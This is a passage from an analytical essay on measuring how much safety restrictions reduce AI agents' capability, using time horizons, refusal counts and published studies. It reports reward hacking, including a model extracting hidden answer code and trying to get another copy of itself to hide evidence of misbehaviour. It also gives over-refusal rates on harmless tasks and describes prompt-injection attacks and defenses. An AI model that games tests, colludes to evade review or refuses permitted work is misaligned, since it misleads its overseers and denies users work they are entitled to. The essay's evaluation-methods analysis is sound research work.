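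A scaffold's effect may not cancel out even when both models use the same one. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents in 51 combinations of 11 models and 5 scaffolds, and found that the scaffold's effect on safety varied by model. A restricted model might do well in a scaffold that handles its questions sensibly and badly in one that treats them as errors. Testing both models in at least two scaffolds would reveal such a difference.

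### Why released models are a poor substitute

Comparing a cautious released model with a less cautious one is not a good substitute for comparing matched pairs, which companies rarely publish. The results that Kang and colleagues collected show why. Besides OSWorld, they used OS-BLIND, in which harmless instructions lead the agent into situations where it could do harm.

| Model | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND harm avoided |
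|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 27.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on the full mix | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Comparing the top two models, or the bottom two, doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models also differ in their makers, training data and often size. The first comparison would suggest that safety training lowers capability by ten points, and the second that it raises capability by almost four.

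A difference in safety may be a side effect of capability training. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of the open model Qwen3-235B. The standard version refused 74 percent of harmful tasks, while the version trained to reason at length refused 27 percent. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning weakened the model's earlier safety training. If so, the gap in capability between the two versions would mostly measure the benefit of reasoning training.

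Two versions with the same name can also differ substantially. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, copies saved at different points in its development. The newer one was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If Anthropic had added a safety restriction between the two checkpoints, the general improvement could have hidden any resulting loss of capability. In its January note, METR advises against reading much into whether a released model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. Many safety restrictions could plausibly have effects of that size.

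Developers can enable better comparisons by giving outside testers more than one version of a model. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of its safeguards. METR's published results don't compare the two versions' time horizons. Such a comparison would show how much a training restriction changes the horizon only if the versions differed in their training, not just in an external filter.

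### Counting refusals

METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, some from hacking contests. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may fail these tasks even if it has the skill to complete them. If a fifth of the tasks at every length involved hacking and the 12-hour agent refused them all, its horizon would fall to 5.1 hours at 50 percent success and to zero at 80 percent, the same as if it refused 20 percent of tasks at random. It would still do all other tasks as well as before.

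This loss counts as a cost for a company that sells to security teams and loses customers, but not for one that wants its model to refuse all hacking work. It therefore makes sense to publish one horizon ratio for all the tasks and another that excludes the category the model is supposed to refuse. The second ratio may be much less precise, because the suite has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's original suite.

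When an agent refuses harmless work, everyone is worse off. Ma and colleagues gave agents 60 harmless tasks along with 375 harmful ones. When agents had to choose their own tools, GPT-5 refused about 8 percent of the harmless tasks, while the standard Qwen3-235B refused none. If safety training caused all of GPT-5's refusals and they were equally common at every task length, refusals at that rate would shorten the 12-hour agent's horizon by 26 percent at the 50 percent threshold and 59 percent at the 80 percent threshold. These estimates are rough because 8 percent of 60 tasks is only about five.

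The refusal rate also depends on the set-up. GPT-5-Mini refused 10 percent of the harmless tasks when it chose its own tools, but 35 percent when Ma and colleagues told it which tool to use at each step. A developer who applied the rate from one set-up to another could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

Some apparent refusals are failures of ability. Ma and colleagues found that agents could seem safer on more complex tasks because they were unable to carry them out. *V³AST-Bench* addresses this with "capability twins", companion tasks that test whether an agent can do the same kind of work. An agent that completes the twin but not the risky task has probably avoided the harm, while one that fails both may lack the skill. After a horizon test, a developer could similarly reword each refused task to remove whatever sounded dangerous and run it again. If the restricted model then succeeds,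 it still has the skill.

### Questions that nobody answers

A stop-and-ask rule creates a different scoring problem, because most automated tests have nobody to reply. Suppose the baseline model completes 50 of 100 twelve-hour tasks. The restricted model stops to ask permission on 14 of them and would complete 7 of those if told to continue. Without a reply, it completes 43 tasks, and its 50 percent horizon falls from 12 hours to 7.5, assuming a slope of 0.6. If the scaffold always replies "go ahead", the model completes 50 tasks and its horizon doesn't fall.

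Neither result describes what a customer would experience. The 100 tasks represent 1,200 hours of human work. If a person took five minutes to answer each of the 14 questions, the answers would take only 70 minutes in total. The delay would be much longer if the agent asked at night and waited until morning. The developer should therefore report both horizons and the number of questions per task, so that customers can estimate how much time the questions would add.

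An automatic "go ahead" also approves dangerous steps, so these runs can show whether the model can still finish the job, but not whether the restriction makes the agent safer. A person, or another model given the user's goals, could give more realistic answers. That adds variation, so the two models being compared should get replies from the same source.

### Counting reward hacks

The choice of scoring rule matters most when a model cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

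METR normally counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50 percent time horizon of about 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), because this left no data for several important long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

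If a safety restriction stopped a model like this from cheating and changed nothing else, the model's horizon would fall by more than 95 percent with hacks counted as successes, but would stay the same or rise with hacks counted as failures. It could rise because the model may honestly solve some of the tasks it used to cheat on.

A smaller example shows how each rule produces its answer. Out of 100 tasks, a baseline model solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. The restricted model never cheats, and it solves the same 50 tasks plus 8 of the 20 on which the baseline cheated.

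| Treatment of hacks | Baseline model | Restricted model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| Count as failures | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Discard the hacked runs | 62.5% | 58% | −4.5 points |
| Drop the hacked tasks for both models | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |

Counting hacks as failures is the best rule for estimating useful work, since a customer gains nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests. But this rule can understate the baseline model's ability, because the model might also have solved 8 of those 20 tasks if it had tried. A developer can check by rerunning the baseline model on those tasks with an explicit instruction not to cheat. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the instruction may help. If the baseline model then solves the 8 tasks, the restriction improved the model's behavior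 without changing its skill.

Discarding only the hacked runs is the hardest rule to defend, because models may cheat more often on tasks they find difficult. The rule would then remove hard tasks from the baseline model's results but leave them in the restricted model's.

All of these rules depend on reviewers noticing the cheating. METR worries that future models may learn to avoid detection, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. If a restriction taught a model to hide its hacks instead of stopping them, reviewers would count more of them as honest successes, and the restriction would appear to increase capability. Reviewers should also judge the runs without knowing which model produced them, so that they don't look harder for cheating in one model's runs than in the other's.

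### Losses in published studies

The measured effect of safety training on general performance ranges from a nearly total loss to a small gain, and seems to depend heavily on the kind of training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that training on safety data "will inevitably" cause, but these measurements don't support "inevitably".

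In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found some of the largest losses, in models that reason at length before answering. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, separately on two sets of 1,000 safety examples, going through each set five times. DirectRefusal paired harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain's answers included long reasoning. The model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 percent to 56.3 percent with SafeChain and 32.5 percent with DirectRefusal. The share of harmful questions it answered harmfully fell from 60.4 percent to 30.8 percent with SafeChain and 0.8 percent with DirectRefusal.

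DirectRefusal made the model much safer but also worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it was built from, which scored 40.8 percent. One likely reason is that 1,000 examples of very short thinking taught it to think less about everything. Huang and colleagues had no neutral control to test this, such as another copy trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning. If that copy had also lost 30 points, the cause would have been the format of the examples, not the refusals.

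Another of their results suggests that some of the loss had little to do with safety. They trained a different reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 49.5 to 41.4 percent, but its rate of harmful answers did not improve, going from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on the same test, perhaps because SafeChain's answers came from a closely related model and resembled its own.

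Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found that agents can lose even more from defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the agent will read. StruQ trains a model to use special markers to separate the user's instructions from other text, and SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that ignore the hidden instructions. Li and Zhao ran models with and without these defenses on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test of office, banking and travel tasks, with a limit of ten steps. They also added attack-like phrases to about 30 percent of tool results to see whether the wording alone would disrupt the agents.

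| Model | Defense | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The two StruQ models failed at the first step about equally often, but Llama-3 lost 6 points and Mistral lost 36. The scaffold lets an agent retry after a bad step, and Llama-3 usually recovered while Mistral usually got stuck. An agent's first response is therefore a poor predictor of how much work it will finish.

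Meta's own version of SecAlign completed 85.6 percent of the tasks, only one percentage point less than the undefended Llama-3-8B, so Li and Zhao's conclusion that defense training systematically destroys agents' competence is too strong. The comparison is imperfect, because Meta built its version on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. In every case, the percentages of tasks completed and of runs that reached the ten-step limit add up to 100, so "completed" may mean only that the agent finished within ten steps, whether or not its answer was right.

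These losses also came with little gain in safety. On a separate set of 289 attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7 percent and the SecAlign version refused 26.7 percent. The drop in completed tasks mostly shows that the training went wrong, though a developer who saw only that drop might mistake it for a tradeoff for better protection.

Safety training during pretraining seems to reduce capabilities less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, this model chose the bad one 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on ordinary text. Their interventions lowered the average score on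 seven common capability tests by at most 4 points.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on a similar amount of synthetic text about AI systems behaving badly. This is close to the control that Huang and colleagues lacked, because it can separate the effect of training on many synthetic documents from the effect of their content. The main limitation is that common capability tests consist of separate questions, so they can't show whether an agent would stop too often or give up halfway through a long task.

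Better training methods may reduce the loss further. Sun and colleagues first measure which directions of change in a model's parameters would affect its performance on a small sample of general tasks. They then remove the part of each safety training update that points in those directions. With two stages of safety training, this method raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for Llama3.1-8B. These averages combine safety and general tests, so they don't show how much capability the models still lost.

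The study by Kang and colleagues is the most useful for developers of agents because it has a matched control and tests long sequences of actions. Adding the 81 refusals to the ordinary demonstrations lowered the OSWorld score by half a point, to 48.5 percent, and raised the share of harm avoided from 6.7 to 67.7 percent. With many more refusals, the score fell to 43.2 percent and the agent avoided no more harm. Adding only the demonstrations of avoiding a hazard and finishing the job raised the score to 53.2 percent. The agent may have learned less about how to continue a task because the extra refusals taught it when to stop.

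Kang and colleagues then gave the model trained on the full mix a round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. Its OSWorld score rose to 54.2 percent, and the share of harm it avoided fell by only two points. They didn't give the same training to the model without safety data, so we don't know whether that model would have gained more.

### Converting an OSWorld score into a horizon

OSWorld's tasks have human completion times, so these scores can be converted to time horizons. When a test has only a published overall score, METR assumes that the success curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time (a β of about 0.87). It then predicts the success rate on each task from its human time and finds the horizon at which the average prediction equals the actual score.

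People take a median of roughly 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks. METR divides OSWorld times by 0.72, the share of tasks that people complete, which gives a median of about 2.6 minutes. The table assumes that task lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with two thirds of tasks between 1 and 7 minutes. Each change is relative to the model trained only on ordinary demonstrations, whose 50 percent horizon is about 2.5 minutes under these assumptions.

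| Added safety data | OSWorld score | Change in 50% horizon, β = 0.87 | Change for β from 1.1 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | – | – |
| Hazard avoidance | 53.2% | +25% | +21% to +35% |
| Hazard avoidance and refusals | 49.7% | +4% | +3% to +5% |
| Refusals | 48.5% | −3% | −2% to −4% |
| Many more refusals | 43.2% | −27% | −23% to −34% |

In the last row, the horizon falls from about 2.5 minutes to 1.8, a loss of 27 percent. Nearly all the assumptions about task length affect both horizons alike. Doubling the time humans need for every task would leave the ratio between the horizons unchanged, and if all the tasks were equally long, the loss would be 24 percent.

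Sampling error adds more uncertainty than the choice of slope. OSWorld has about 360 tasks. If each model attempted every task once and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval for the difference in scores would run from about 1 to 11 points. At a β of 0.87, that would correspond to a horizon loss of 4 to 45 percent. Kang and colleagues could narrow this range with a paired bootstrap on the results for individual tasks. The smaller changes of 3 and 4 percent can't be distinguished from zero.

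The slope might also lie outside the range in the table. METR took its value from software tasks, whereas OSWorld attributes 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A long task may need more clicks than a short one, but not in proportion to the time it takes a person. If the slope were 0.36, the lowest at which METR considers a horizon meaningful, the loss would be about half. On METR's own software suite, this method gave horizons that were usually within 25 percent of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a much steeper slope than METR assumed, it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. The error from a wrong slope does not cancel in a ratio of two horizons, because it does not change both by the same factor.

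### Scores near the top of a test

The OSWorld conversion is fairly stable because both scores are close to 50 percent. Near 100 percent, a small change in the score becomes a very large change in the horizon. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent. An informal calculation converted this 13-point rise into an increase in the 50 percent horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. It assumed a fixed slope and estimated task lengths from the times at which programmers saved their work.

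If safety training lowered the stronger model's score by one point, to 92.9 percent, its horizon on the same curve would fall by about six hours. A one-point loss from the weaker model's 80.8 percent would shorten its horizon by only about half an hour. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so one point is five tasks, and a few faulty tests or unlucky runs could easily produce a false loss of six hours.

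The estimated increase in the horizon also depends on the highest possible score, which nobody knows exactly. If 5 percent of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 95 percent, and a score of 93.9 would mean the model had solved almost 99 percent of the solvable tasks. The same two scores would then imply more than a twentyfold increase in the horizon instead of a sixfold one. An error in the assumed maximum would also distort the measured capability loss from a safety restriction, since both models would score close to that maximum.

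Scores near the maximum can't be converted into time horizons. AISI's hacking suite has six tasks that take experts eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons. Tightening the limit until the models start to fail would bring scores back into a measurable range, but it would also penalize a restricted model for every extra check it writes out, so longer tasks would be a better solution.
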